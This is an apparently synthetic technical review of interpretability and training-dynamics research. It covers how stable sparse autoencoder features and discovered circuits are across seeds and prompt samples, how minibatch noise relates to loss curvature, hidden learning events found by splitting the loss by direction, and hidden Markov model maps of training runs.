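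The theory's guarantee covers only the most common features, so it does little to show whether the rest are real. Paulo and Belrose's evidence on the rest is mixed. Features found with only one seed were harder to describe on average, and the features that activated least often were the least likely to recur across seeds. As they added seeds, the share of unmatched features seemed to level off above zero, although nine seeds are too few to be sure. But some unmatched features had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other SAE activated on single characters inside longer words.

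SAEs can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights, so a feature's clear meaning doesn't show that the model uses it. A better test would be to remove the feature's direction from the model's activity and check whether the model then handles those citations differently. Paulo and Belrose think of an SAE as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, and don't think there is a single correct division.

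Features that appear with both seeds can still depend on the SAE's size. Of the 512 features in the smallest Gemini SAE, 470 had a match in the SAE trained with the other seed, but only 303 had one in every larger SAE. At least 167 features were therefore repeatable at one size and missing at some larger size. Peng and colleagues attribute such cases to blending, in which a small SAE merges concepts that often occur together. It may merge them the same way each time. For example, one feature in the 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had separate features for them.

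### Circuits as statistical estimates

Circuit discovery has a similar problem, although much of its variation comes from the choice of prompts. In Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a circuit is an estimate calculated from a sample, like an average in an opinion poll. The method gives each edge, meaning a connection between two components, a score on each prompt:

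score = output with the edge's value taken from an altered prompt − normal output

It then averages the scores over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. Computing every score exactly takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the scores from gradients, using edge attribution patching (EAP).

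Méloux and colleagues computed the exact scores in GPT-2 small for the task of identifying which of two named people is receiving something. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The exact scores vary because an edge really can matter more for one prompt than for another, while the extra variation with EAP comes from the approximation.

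When a method keeps a fixed number of edges, small differences in score can produce different circuits. Suppose edge A has a true average effect of 1.0 and edge B has 0.9, each with a standard deviation across prompts equal to its average. Over 100 prompts, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.10 and 0.09. If the errors are independent, B scores higher than A about 23% of the time, and if only one place is left in the circuit, B is then included instead of A.

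To see how much this matters, the team drew 100 new datasets from each original one by picking prompts at random with replacement (the bootstrap), and searched for a circuit in each. The overlap between two such circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all distinct edges, averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that overlap would share about 72 edges. Circuits from newly generated prompts overlapped more, at 0.790, and so did circuits from paraphrased prompts, at 0.799, though the paraphrase figure covers only two of the tasks. This is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new prompts.

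The settings of the method had an even larger effect in some cases. On a task about completing a range of years, two versions of EAP applied to a Llama model found circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only three edges in common. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the rate of differing answers doesn't show which circuit is better. On the task with two names, every version produced a circuit of 12 edges or fewer whose answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. The differences between those circuits reveal little about the mechanism, because none reproduced the behaviour.

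Méloux and colleagues call for future work to separate variation caused by the approximation from real variation between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, begins to do this. It attributes part of the variation between samples of prompts to EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP, and proposes a replacement called CEAP that reduces it. Variation between phrasings arises because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. A better estimator would not remove that variation, and the paper concludes that no single circuit can explain a task that people can phrase in countless ways. A circuit that works well on average can also score very poorly on individual prompts, but the paper considers this third kind of variation mostly harmless, since it often results from how the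 score is defined.

These results also affect comparisons between training runs. Baherwani and colleagues found that the most effective heads for different copying prompts overlapped far more in some Pythia runs than in others. That could be a difference between the runs, but the runs might rank differently with a new set of prompts.

### Keeping only the stable part

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with unstable circuits by discarding the unstable components. For each class of image, such as crocodiles, they start with 50 photographs and an existing method for finding circuits. They delete each photograph with probability 0.6, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat the process 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if the results show with high confidence that it would appear in more than 95% of such searches.

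The team proves that a component's place is then safe against any r additions, removals or replacements in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

τ is the required share of searches and p is the deletion probability. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 photographs. For language tasks, the team used values of p up to 0.99. At p = 0.99, the guarantee covers dozens of changes, but with 100 prompts, each search uses only one prompt on average.

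When the team repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 image classes, the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. These seeds determine which photographs the procedure deletes. The network and the original 50 photographs stayed the same, so the result shows that the tool's seed now adds very little variation, but not that a network trained from another seed would have the same circuit. The overlap is also high largely because of the method, since two rounds of 1,000 searches can differ only on components close to the 95% threshold.

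Making a circuit more stable could mean leaving out parts that matter. Anani and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because their certified circuits identified 95% of the photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits about twice the size. However, the full network identified only 78%, so the certified circuits do not reproduce its mistakes. They also tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so the crocodile circuit would get a perfect score if it labelled every photograph "crocodile".

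### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits with few edges in common may still describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia models of different sizes. Each model had to continue a sequence of unrelated words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The team used five kinds of prompt, made from rare words, common words, two groups in between, or a mix. For each model and kind of prompt, they searched for a circuit three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

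In the largest model, circuits for rare and common words had an average overlap of 0.366. Repeated searches within one frequency condition overlapped by only 0.385, so variation between searches accounted for nearly all the apparent difference between rare and common words. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.763 between conditions and 0.795 within one. The gap between the two overlaps was statistically reliable at every model size but never exceeded 0.032.

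The team then tested whether the edges that differed between conditions were specialised. They took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one, such as the rare-word condition. The improvement in the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as in the added edges' own condition, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly in their own. Only 1% to 2% of the added edges appeared in all three searches.

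Edges that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Requiring an edge to appear in every search can therefore discard parts the network needs, probably because several edges can do the same job and each search keeps a different one.

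A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed, by disabling components, that copying and answering from memory relied on different parts of the model. Their method then correctly detected differences in both structure and function. On the Pythia models, it could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they did not use it to examine individual features or positions in the text.

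The title's "one mechanism" refers to different circuits found in a single trained network. Two training runs are harder to compare this way, because the test moves edges from one circuit into another, and an edge in one network doesn't automatically correspond to an edge in a separately trained one. A researcher could instead search each network several times, keep the edges that most searches find, and compare what those edges do.

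### Averaging over networks

Averaging repeated measurements of one network is different from averaging measurements of many networks, as saliency maps for image classifiers show. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and the basic kind uses the gradient of the answer with respect to each pixel. For a fixed network and image, this calculation involves no random choices, so there is no tool seed to vary. But in 2023, researchers found that these maps change with the network's random initialisation, and that averaging the maps of many trained networks produces a cleaner map.

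Averaging maps from many networks reduces the random differences between them. If the speckle in each map is independent, averaging 100 maps cuts it to a tenth, while anything all the networks respond to stays at full strength. The average is therefore a good guide to what a training recipe usually produces.

But the speckle is part of how each network responds, and averaging treats every difference between networks as speckle. Suppose half the networks recognise a bird by its beak and the other half by the branch it sits on. The average map would highlight both at half strength, although no network uses both. If a pixel raises the score in half the networks and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average would show no effect. Sorting the individual maps into groups before averaging would reveal the split. Even when the average map is clean, any one classifier may still rely on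 the branch.

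## What minibatch noise shows about the loss landscape

Researchers can study noise within a single training run because the weights keep moving after the loss levels off. Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and the pushes are much stronger along some directions in weight space than others. If the loss is also most sensitive to changes along the directions with the strongest pushes, a record of the noise shows roughly which weight changes affect the loss most.

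The noise covariance, C, describes the strength of the pushes. Suppose the batch size is B, there are N training examples, gᵢ is the gradient of example i and g is the average gradient. Then

C = (1/B) [ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ ]

The noise has covariance matrix C, so its variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. This equals the variance of the individual examples' gradients along v, divided by the batch size.

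### Why examples disagree more in some directions

When the loss is half the squared error, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by how fast its prediction changes with each weight. Gradients therefore vary most between examples for the weights that affect the predictions most.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 3 or −3 and x₂ is 1 or −1. At the best weights, its predictions are still off by 0.1, and for any given inputs they are too high half the time and too low the other half. With batches of one example, the gradient is ±0.3 for w₁ and ±0.1 for w₂, so the noise variances are 0.09 and 0.01. The curvature is 9 along w₁, the average of x₁², and 1 along w₂, the average of x₂². Both the noise variance and the curvature are nine times as large along w₁ as along w₂.

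Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, give a general version of this result:

C ≈ (2L/B) G

Here L is the loss, and G is built from the gradients of the predictions just as C is from the gradients of the loss, but without subtracting the average. In the example, L is 0.005, so 2L is 0.01, and curvatures of 9 and 1 give noise variances of 0.09 and 0.01.

The approximation requires the average gradient to be small and the size of an example's error to be unrelated to how its prediction depends on the weights. For G to equal the Hessian, H, the errors must also be small. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can't hold in general. They measured how similar C and G were during training, on a scale where 1 means the same shape, and found values close to 1 in all four kinds of model they tested. But this measure depends mostly on the few sharpest directions,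 so it is weak evidence about the many flat ones.

### When the match with curvature fails

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so the second derivative of their sum with respect to the weights is zero. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) uses this fact to show that if the answers occur as often as the model predicts, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient on example i, equals H, the average second derivative of the loss. If the average gradient is also near zero, the covariance C of the minibatch gradient is about H/B, where B is the batch size.

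Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that each training example has one fixed answer. To match the data, the model would have to give that answer a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights.

The mismatch can be large even when the model is nearly certain. With two possible answers, if the model gives the correct one probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score has size 1 − p, and the curvature is p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.09. At p = 0.99, they are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The ratio falls from about 0.11 to 0.01, so the mismatch grows as the model fits the example better. Noise and curvature could still be proportional across directions, but only if the model's confidence on an example were unrelated to which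 weights that example depends on.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that curvature and noise variance have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every curvature by 10 and every noise variance by 100, so no fixed constant can relate the two. The formula from Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes the loss.

Low minibatch noise in a direction doesn't guarantee that the loss is flat in that direction. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2023) studies networks with no nonlinear function between layers. When such a network has more weights than training examples, it can fit every example exactly. Every gradient is then zero, so there is no noise, but moving the weights can still raise the loss. The researchers also found clear differences between the noise covariance and the Hessian without a perfect fit, when there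 were only slightly more examples than weights.

A looser link between noise and sharpness seems to be widespread. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) found stronger minibatch noise in sharper directions in several layers of diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It derives this link from a theorem that doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

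### How far one weight wanders

The noise covariance describes the random pushes that minibatches give the weights, but researchers often record how far the weights move in response. The two can differ because the loss pulls a weight back harder where the curvature is high.

Consider one weight near the bottom of a valley with loss hθ²/2, where h is the curvature and θ is the weight's distance from the bottom. The gradient is hθ, so the update rule becomes

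θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₖ − ηξₖ

Suppose the noise ξₖ has variance s and is independent from one step to the next. The two terms on the right are then independent, so their variances add. In the long run the variance of θ stops changing. Calling its final value V gives

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s

Moving the V terms to one side gives V × ηh(2 − ηh) = η²s, and therefore

V = ηs / [h(2 − ηh)]

The long-run variance of the weight is ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), where η is the step size, σ² is the noise variance and h is the curvature. The formula holds when ηh is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the variance grows without limit.

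With a step size of 0.01, the formula gives these spreads for a gentle and a steep direction:

| Noise variance | Spread at curvature 1 | Spread at curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in both directions | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Equal to the curvature | 0.0050 | 0.0053 |
| Equal to the curvature squared | 0.0050 | 0.0526 |

If the noise is the same in every direction, the weight wanders less in the steep direction. This happens in posterior sampling, where researchers deliberately add equal noise in every direction. If the noise variance equals the curvature, the stronger pull toward the minimum offsets the stronger noise, and the weight wanders almost equally far in both directions. If the noise variance equals the curvature squared, the weight's variance is about ten times larger in the steep direction, so it typically wanders a little over three times as far.

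*Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) describes a simple model that produces the squared case. In this model, each batch has the same loss valley as the full data, shifted sideways by a small random amount. Shifting a valley of curvature h by a distance m changes the gradient by hm, so the variance of the noise grows with h².

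### Larger movements in steeper directions

Feng and Tu (2020) reported in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* that a network's weights move more in directions where the loss is steep. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Late in training, when the loss was changing slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers over ten epochs (passes through the data). They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the weights varied most.

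Researchers measured the variance of the weights along each direction and the flatness, F, which is the width of the region where the loss stays below about 2.7 times its minimum. The variance was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴ at several batch sizes and step sizes, so directions with half the width had about 16 times the variance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) treats this inverse variance-flatness relation as an anomaly, because in ordinary physical systems a flatter valley allows more movement.

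Curvature is proportional to 1/F², so the variance grew surprisingly steeply, roughly with the square of the curvature. In the valley formula, the variance for small steps is about ηs/2h, so the noise variance s would have to grow roughly with the cube of the curvature h. None of the arguments above leads to a cubic relation. Feng and Tu's theory predicted that the variance would be proportional to curvature (F⁻²), and they attributed the discrepancy to the theory's approximations.

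### Noise that cancels over an epoch

The valley formula assumes that noise is independent from one step to the next. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) shows that this is false for the usual way of training, which uses every example once per epoch. In the earlier example with gradients of 3, 5, 1 and −1, if the first batch contains 3 and 5, its noise is +2. The second batch must then contain 1 and −1, so its noise is −2.

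As long as the weights barely change, the noise over a whole epoch adds up to zero. With M batches per epoch, the noise in any two batches from the same epoch has a correlation of −1/(M − 1). For 1,000 batches that is only about −0.001, but these small correlations add up over the epoch.

The cancellation matters more the longer a push lasts. A push fades over roughly 1/(ηh) steps as the valley pulls the weight back. In a steep direction, it fades long before the rest of the epoch can cancel it, so the valley formula still works. In a flat direction, most of the push remains when the opposing pushes arrive, so the weight wanders less than the formula predicts.

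For plain SGD, the change happens at a curvature of about 3/(ηM). With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 batches per epoch, this is 0.3, so the cancellation hardly affects the two directions in the table. Below it, the spread is about

V ≈ η²sM / 6

At a curvature of 0.01, with noise variance equal to the curvature, cancellation reduces the spread from 0.0050 to about 0.00017. In flat directions like this one, the spread is proportional to the noise variance, so it rises with curvature even when the noise variance is only proportional to curvature.

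Kühn and Rosenow tested this on LeNet, a small image classifier with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They recorded the weights for 20 more epochs, or 20,000 steps, along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature. Their version of SGD used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and changes the crossover point. In the flatter directions, the variance of the weights grew with curvature to the power 1.077, close to the predicted 1. In the steeper directions, the variance was roughly constant, also as predicted. They suggest that the exponent is slightly above 1 because the noise covariance isn't exactly proportional to the Hessian.

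They also changed the noise directly by drawing each batch from all the examples, including ones the network had already seen in that epoch. The correlations disappeared and the spread of the weights changed considerably. This is good evidence that reusing data in epochs limits movement in flat directions. But the measurements cover only a late stage of training, when a simple valley describes the loss reasonably well, not the earlier stages, when the loss changes quickly.

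### A pattern that PCA exaggerates

Part of the steepness that Feng and Tu found probably comes from PCA itself. PCA selects the directions in which the weights happened to move most, so in a short recording chance movements look like real differences. Kühn and Rosenow simulated 2,500 weights with the same curvature and noise in every direction, and recorded 12,000 steps. The spread looked very uneven along the PCA directions, although it was even along the original ones.

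They made the same comparison on the 450 weights of LeNet's first layer. Along the PCA directions, the variance grew with curvature to the power 1.537. Along the Hessian's own directions, which don't depend on how the weights moved, the power was 1.018. The inverse relation between variance and flatness therefore holds in this layer, but PCA makes it look steeper than it is.

Reusing data in epochs can't be the only cause of the relation. Gross and colleagues derived it for a two-layer linear network while mostly allowing examples to repeat within an epoch. In their model, the relation comes from the way the layers' weights affect each other, and it doesn't arise in a one-layer network.

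### Noise that grows faster than curvature

Zhang and colleagues looked for the exact relation between curvature and noise, rather than curvature and movement. They paired similar examples of the same class from two batches and expressed the difference within each pair as an equivalent small change in the weights. The difference between the two batches' gradients then depends mainly on how sharply each example's loss curves.

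Let hᵢ be the curvature of example i's loss along some direction. The Hessian's curvature in that direction is the average of hᵢ, while the noise variance is roughly proportional to the average of hᵢ². Suppose ten examples each have curvature 1 in one direction, while in another direction one example has curvature 10 and the rest have 0. The average curvature is 1 in both directions, but the average square is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Noise can therefore carry information that the Hessian lacks, because at the same average curvature it is stronger where a few examples account for most of that curvature.

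The team fitted the relation

noise variance ∝ curvature^γ

and proved that, near a minimum where no example's loss curves downward, γ should lie between 1 and 2. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three, six or ten classes, repeating each setting four times. In each network they studied one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights. These are the exponents for ten classes:

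| Data and network | γ with cross-entropy | γ with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.08 | 1.01 |

Across settings, γ ranged from 1.08 to 1.51 with cross-entropy and from 0.96 to 1.12 with squared error. A few squared-error values fell slightly below the theoretical limit of 1. In the valley example, an exponent of 1.51 would make the variance in the steep direction about 3.4 times that in the gentle one, while an exponent of 1.08 would make it only 1.3 times as large. The network and the loss therefore affect how clearly the movement of the weights reveals steep directions.

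The exponent also varies within a network. In one network with four hidden layers, it fell from layer to layer towards the output, and the layers together did not follow a single power law. Batch size and step size changed it too. Nobody can therefore use one network's exponent to convert noise into curvature in another.

To find out why the two losses differ, the team took the examples with the sharpest curvature, replaced each one's largest curvature with the average for that group, and recalculated C and H. With cross-entropy, γ fell towards 1, while with squared error little changed. So under cross-entropy, the examples with the sharpest curvature tend to line up with the sharpest directions of the whole network. Zhang and colleagues do not establish why. Uneven confidence could be part of the reason, since in the two-answer example, lowering confidence from 99% to 90% multiplied the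 curvature by 9 but the squared gradient by 100.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* that noise from dropout, like noise from the choice of examples, is linked to sharpness. Their tests included fully connected networks, a convolutional network and a transformer.

### From a sensitive direction to a mechanism

Weight jitter can reveal which directions the loss is sensitive to, if the researcher accounts for how the batches were chosen, how well the network fits the data and how PCA distorts the result. Knowing these directions can be useful even when the mechanism is unknown. For example, Feng and Tu used what they learned about the landscape to limit how much a network forgets an old task while learning a new one.

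But we can't infer what the weights compute from sensitivity alone. A direction could be sensitive because it affects a circuit for recognising wheels, or because it scales all the outputs up and down. A sharp direction also usually combines many weights, which may belong to different circuits.

Much of what a network has learned can lie outside its most sensitive directions. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of LeNet's weights that lay along the 35 sharpest directions, test accuracy fell only from 63% to 54%. Removing 5,000 directions brought it down to 44%, and it took about 7,000 to bring it down to the 10% expected from guessing. Curvature measures the effect of a very small change in the weights, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing part of them.

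The noise also depends on how a network's weights represent its function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged, but it cuts both the noise variance and the curvature to a quarter for the incoming weights and quadruples them for the outgoing ones. A neuron may therefore have noisier gradients than its neighbour only because its weights are scaled differently.

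The extra step is to move the weights a controlled distance along a noisy direction and see what changes. Feng and Tu did this for the first PCA direction, along which the weights drifted steadily. Moving along it roughly amplified the gap between the right class's score and the wrong classes' scores. The largest movement in the recording therefore mostly changed the network's confidence, much like the final-layer scale in the invented example of networks that add numbers.

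To connect a direction to a mechanism, a researcher would also need to find which examples and internal components respond when the weights move along it. Activation patching could then test whether those components produce the change in the output. Repeating the test with other directions of similar curvature would show whether the effect is specific to that direction, since moving the weights in any sharp direction will raise the loss. None of these studies traced a noisy direction to a circuit.

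## Learning events hidden in a smooth loss curve

We can find out what a direction in weight space does by checking which examples the network gets better at as its weights move in that direction. The overall loss can't show this because it averages over all the examples. A network could gain many abilities suddenly, one after another, and still have a smooth loss curve.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

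Suppose a network has to learn 100 skills, each needed for a different 1% of the examples. Learning a skill cuts the loss on its examples from 2.0 to 0.5 but lowers the average loss by only 0.015. If the network learns one skill every 100 steps, the average falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over 10,000 steps in what looks like a straight line. If the loss also fluctuates by 0.05 from batch to batch, the individual drops can't be seen.

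Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, produced this effect in a small network trained on 64 tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether two particular bits in a random string differed, and some tasks came up much more often than others. The losses on individual tasks fell abruptly, at different times. The loss averaged over all the tasks took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

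One example can also depend on several gains. In another of their experiments, the answer was 0 if two hidden bits were both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither bit has an average loss of at least 0.81 bits. If it can compute only one, the lowest average loss is 0.5 bits, because half the time that bit is 0 and the answer must be 1, and half the time it is 1 and the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one task, the network had largely learned to compute one hidden bit by step 750 but needed about 12,000 steps for the other. The loss stayed near 0.5 bits in between.

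Two examples that share a gain can have quite different loss curves, because each may also depend on something else. Grouping examples by their loss curves alone could therefore miss the gain they share.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tries to solve this by splitting each example's loss into parts that belong to different directions in weight space. The method is called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

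They first choose the directions, starting at the first checkpoint with the one in which the overall loss curves most sharply. At each later checkpoint, they add the sharpest direction perpendicular to all those already chosen. These directions also tend to have strong minibatch noise, and the weights may only swing back and forth along them, so the team drops any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole of training.

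Next, they work out how much each direction contributes to the change in each example's loss. Let Δθ be the change in the weights between two checkpoints, b a direction of length one, g the gradient of the example's loss at the earlier checkpoint, and h the curvature of that loss along b. The contribution of b is approximately

(b·g)(b·Δθ) + ½ h (b·Δθ)²

If the weights move 0.1 along b, and the loss on this example has a gradient of −2 and a curvature of 4 in that direction, then the first term is −0.2 and the second is 0.02. The movement therefore lowers the loss by about 0.18. Adding up these contributions from the start of training gives one curve for each example and direction.

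Calculating h separately for every example would take too much compute, so the team estimates it from the curvature of the overall loss. Leaving out the second term gave similar results, so the estimate matters little.

Finally, for each direction, they remove the examples whose loss rises along it, about half on average, and group the remaining examples whose curves are similar. An example can therefore belong to different groups along different directions. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves curves ungrouped if they don't lie close to any group.

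### What the clusters contained

The team first tested the method on a task where they knew which skills to expect. A three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights learned to add two three-digit numbers, and they tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits along 50 directions. Some digits require a carry. In 347 + 125, for example, the units add to 12, so the tens digit is 4 + 2 + 1.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry. With POLCA, the first direction gave a cluster of mostly thousands digits. The second gave a cluster in which 90% of the digits needed a carry, and the best cluster along any direction reached 97%.

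The table compares POLCA with other ways of splitting the loss. The last column gives the share of clusters whose curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these hidden breakthroughs.

| What the team clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
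| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, directions chosen with checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

They then trained a 40-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. In one cluster, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". A third contained similar phrases that did something else, such as continuing a list. Along the same direction, the loss on the second cluster tended to rise when the loss on the third fell, and vice versa, so the two partly cancel in the average. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only a simpler skill, finishing nouns that are split into several tokens, and showed no sudden gains except very early in training.

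### Could noise produce the same clusters?

A late bend is weak evidence of a learning event. The team's formula finds where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, even one that wanders at random. Over 10,000 steps, a random curve's sharpest bend would usually come after step 1,000.

The carry labels are better evidence. About half of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so the 51% from ordinary loss curves is about what a random group would contain. Every cluster had at least 150 digits, and a random group of that size would almost never contain more than 65% carries, so chance can't explain a cluster with 97%.

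But the comparison probably makes POLCA look better than it is, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this arithmetic task. A fairer comparison would test the same settings and direction type on a new task with known skills.

The random directions produced few late bends, which suggests that the late bends depend on choosing sharp directions. But they still gave a cluster in which 90% of the digits needed a carry, although it contained a smaller share of all the carries than POLCA's best cluster did. Digits that need a carry probably have similar gradients, and similar gradients have similar projections onto almost any direction. POLCA can therefore show that these digits belong together without showing that the network learned to carry by moving along one particular direction.

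The Wikipedia text has no true labels. The team gave a cluster a label automatically if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of its tokens at each position, then refined the label by reading the ten most typical examples. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. But English is repetitive, so some random groups of tokens might also qualify for a label. The team doesn't report how often they would, or whether a model trained with another seed gives the same clusters. Either check would make the language results much more convincing.

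### A map of training from forty seeds

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts by comparing many training runs, looking only at the weights and ignoring individual examples. For each checkpoint, it computes 14 statistics, including the overall size of the weights, their average and variance, how unevenly they are distributed, and how strongly each layer can stretch its input.

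They then fit a hidden Markov model to the statistics from all the runs. This kind of model assumes that a system is always in one of a few unseen states, each of which tends to produce its own range of measurements. At each step the system stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on that current state.

Fitting the model assigns every checkpoint to a state. Drawing the states as points and the moves between them as arrows gives a map of training. Van der Wal and colleagues later used the same method to sort the checkpoints of the PolyPythias models.

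Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks for each task. On one task, addition modulo 113, the networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking. All the runs started in the same state and reached a low loss in another. Some went directly between the two, while others passed through one or two more states and took thousands of epochs longer. In the direct runs, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations between the two states. The slower runs began with a fall of either 0.59 or 2.08, so both smaller and larger falls were associated with a delay.

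### Detour states

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs reach good accuracy without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it take longer to do so. To check the second condition, they fitted a linear regression that estimates each run's convergence time, which is when its accuracy passes a set threshold, from the share of training it spent in each state.

| Task | Do the routes fork? | Variation in convergence time explained |
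|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | 97.7% |
| Modular addition, stabilised | No | 51.4% |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | Yes | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 images | No | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 images, destabilised | Yes | 90.5% |
| MNIST digits | No | 4.9% |

The high figures are partly to be expected, because a run that reaches the low-loss state late must have spent longer in the states before it. The regression therefore partly explains convergence time with itself. It also uses the whole run, including the part after convergence, so it does not forecast convergence time. When every run follows the same route, there is little variation left to explain. The 9.4% for CIFAR-100 is about what the regression would give on 40 runs of pure noise.

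The "stabilised" and "destabilised" rows come from interventions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed the same route. The team then removed two parts of the design that make training smoother: batch normalisation, which keeps internal activity within a steady range, and residual connections, which let information skip over layers. Without them, the runs split between a fast route, which took 3,530 steps on average to converge, and a slow one, which took 7,260.

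For modular addition, the team instead added layer normalisation, which also steadies internal activity, and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The networks learned about 30 times faster, and all of them took the same route, without the earlier detours.

A smaller batch makes each step noisier, so here more noise within each run went with less variation between runs. The smaller batch may not have caused the reduction, because the team changed the batch size and layer normalisation at the same time. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches made image classifiers less sensitive to small perturbations, so layer normalisation is the more likely cause.

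These experiments show that the design of a network and its training can determine how much the seed matters. They don't show that a detour state causes the delay, because the new design also changes other aspects of training. To test this directly, one could take a run that has just entered a detour, rescale its weights to match the fast runs, and see whether it learns sooner. Hu and colleagues cite similar experiments by Liu and colleagues (2023), in which keeping the weights at a suitable overall size removed the delay in grokking, and choosing a bad size caused a delay in tasks that don't normally have one.

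### What the states say about language models

In language models, the maps are mostly a single line. Hu and colleagues found one exception, in five runs of BERT that differed only in their seeds. Early in training, the average weight moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, before all five reached about the same value. The loss fell at the same rate in all of them. The runs differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks, but nobody has shown that the early split predicts these differences, which would be hard to do with only five runs.

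Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested whether the order of the training data changes the sequence of states a model passes through in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained Pythia models on the same text, either in random order or sorted by one of three measures of vocabulary, such as the age at which people learn the words. A hidden Markov model fitted to the runs from all the orders together gave the same sequence of states for each order, and sorting mainly changed how long the models spent in each state. In the smallest models, random order gave noisier gradients but no new states.

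This suggests that the states reflect how weights generally develop during training more than what a model is learning at the time. Sorting the text by word frequency, for example, put more computer code near the beginning and more general web text near the end. The models presumably learned about code and web text at different times, yet they passed through the same states. The evidence is limited because only the two smallest model sizes had more than one seed for each order.

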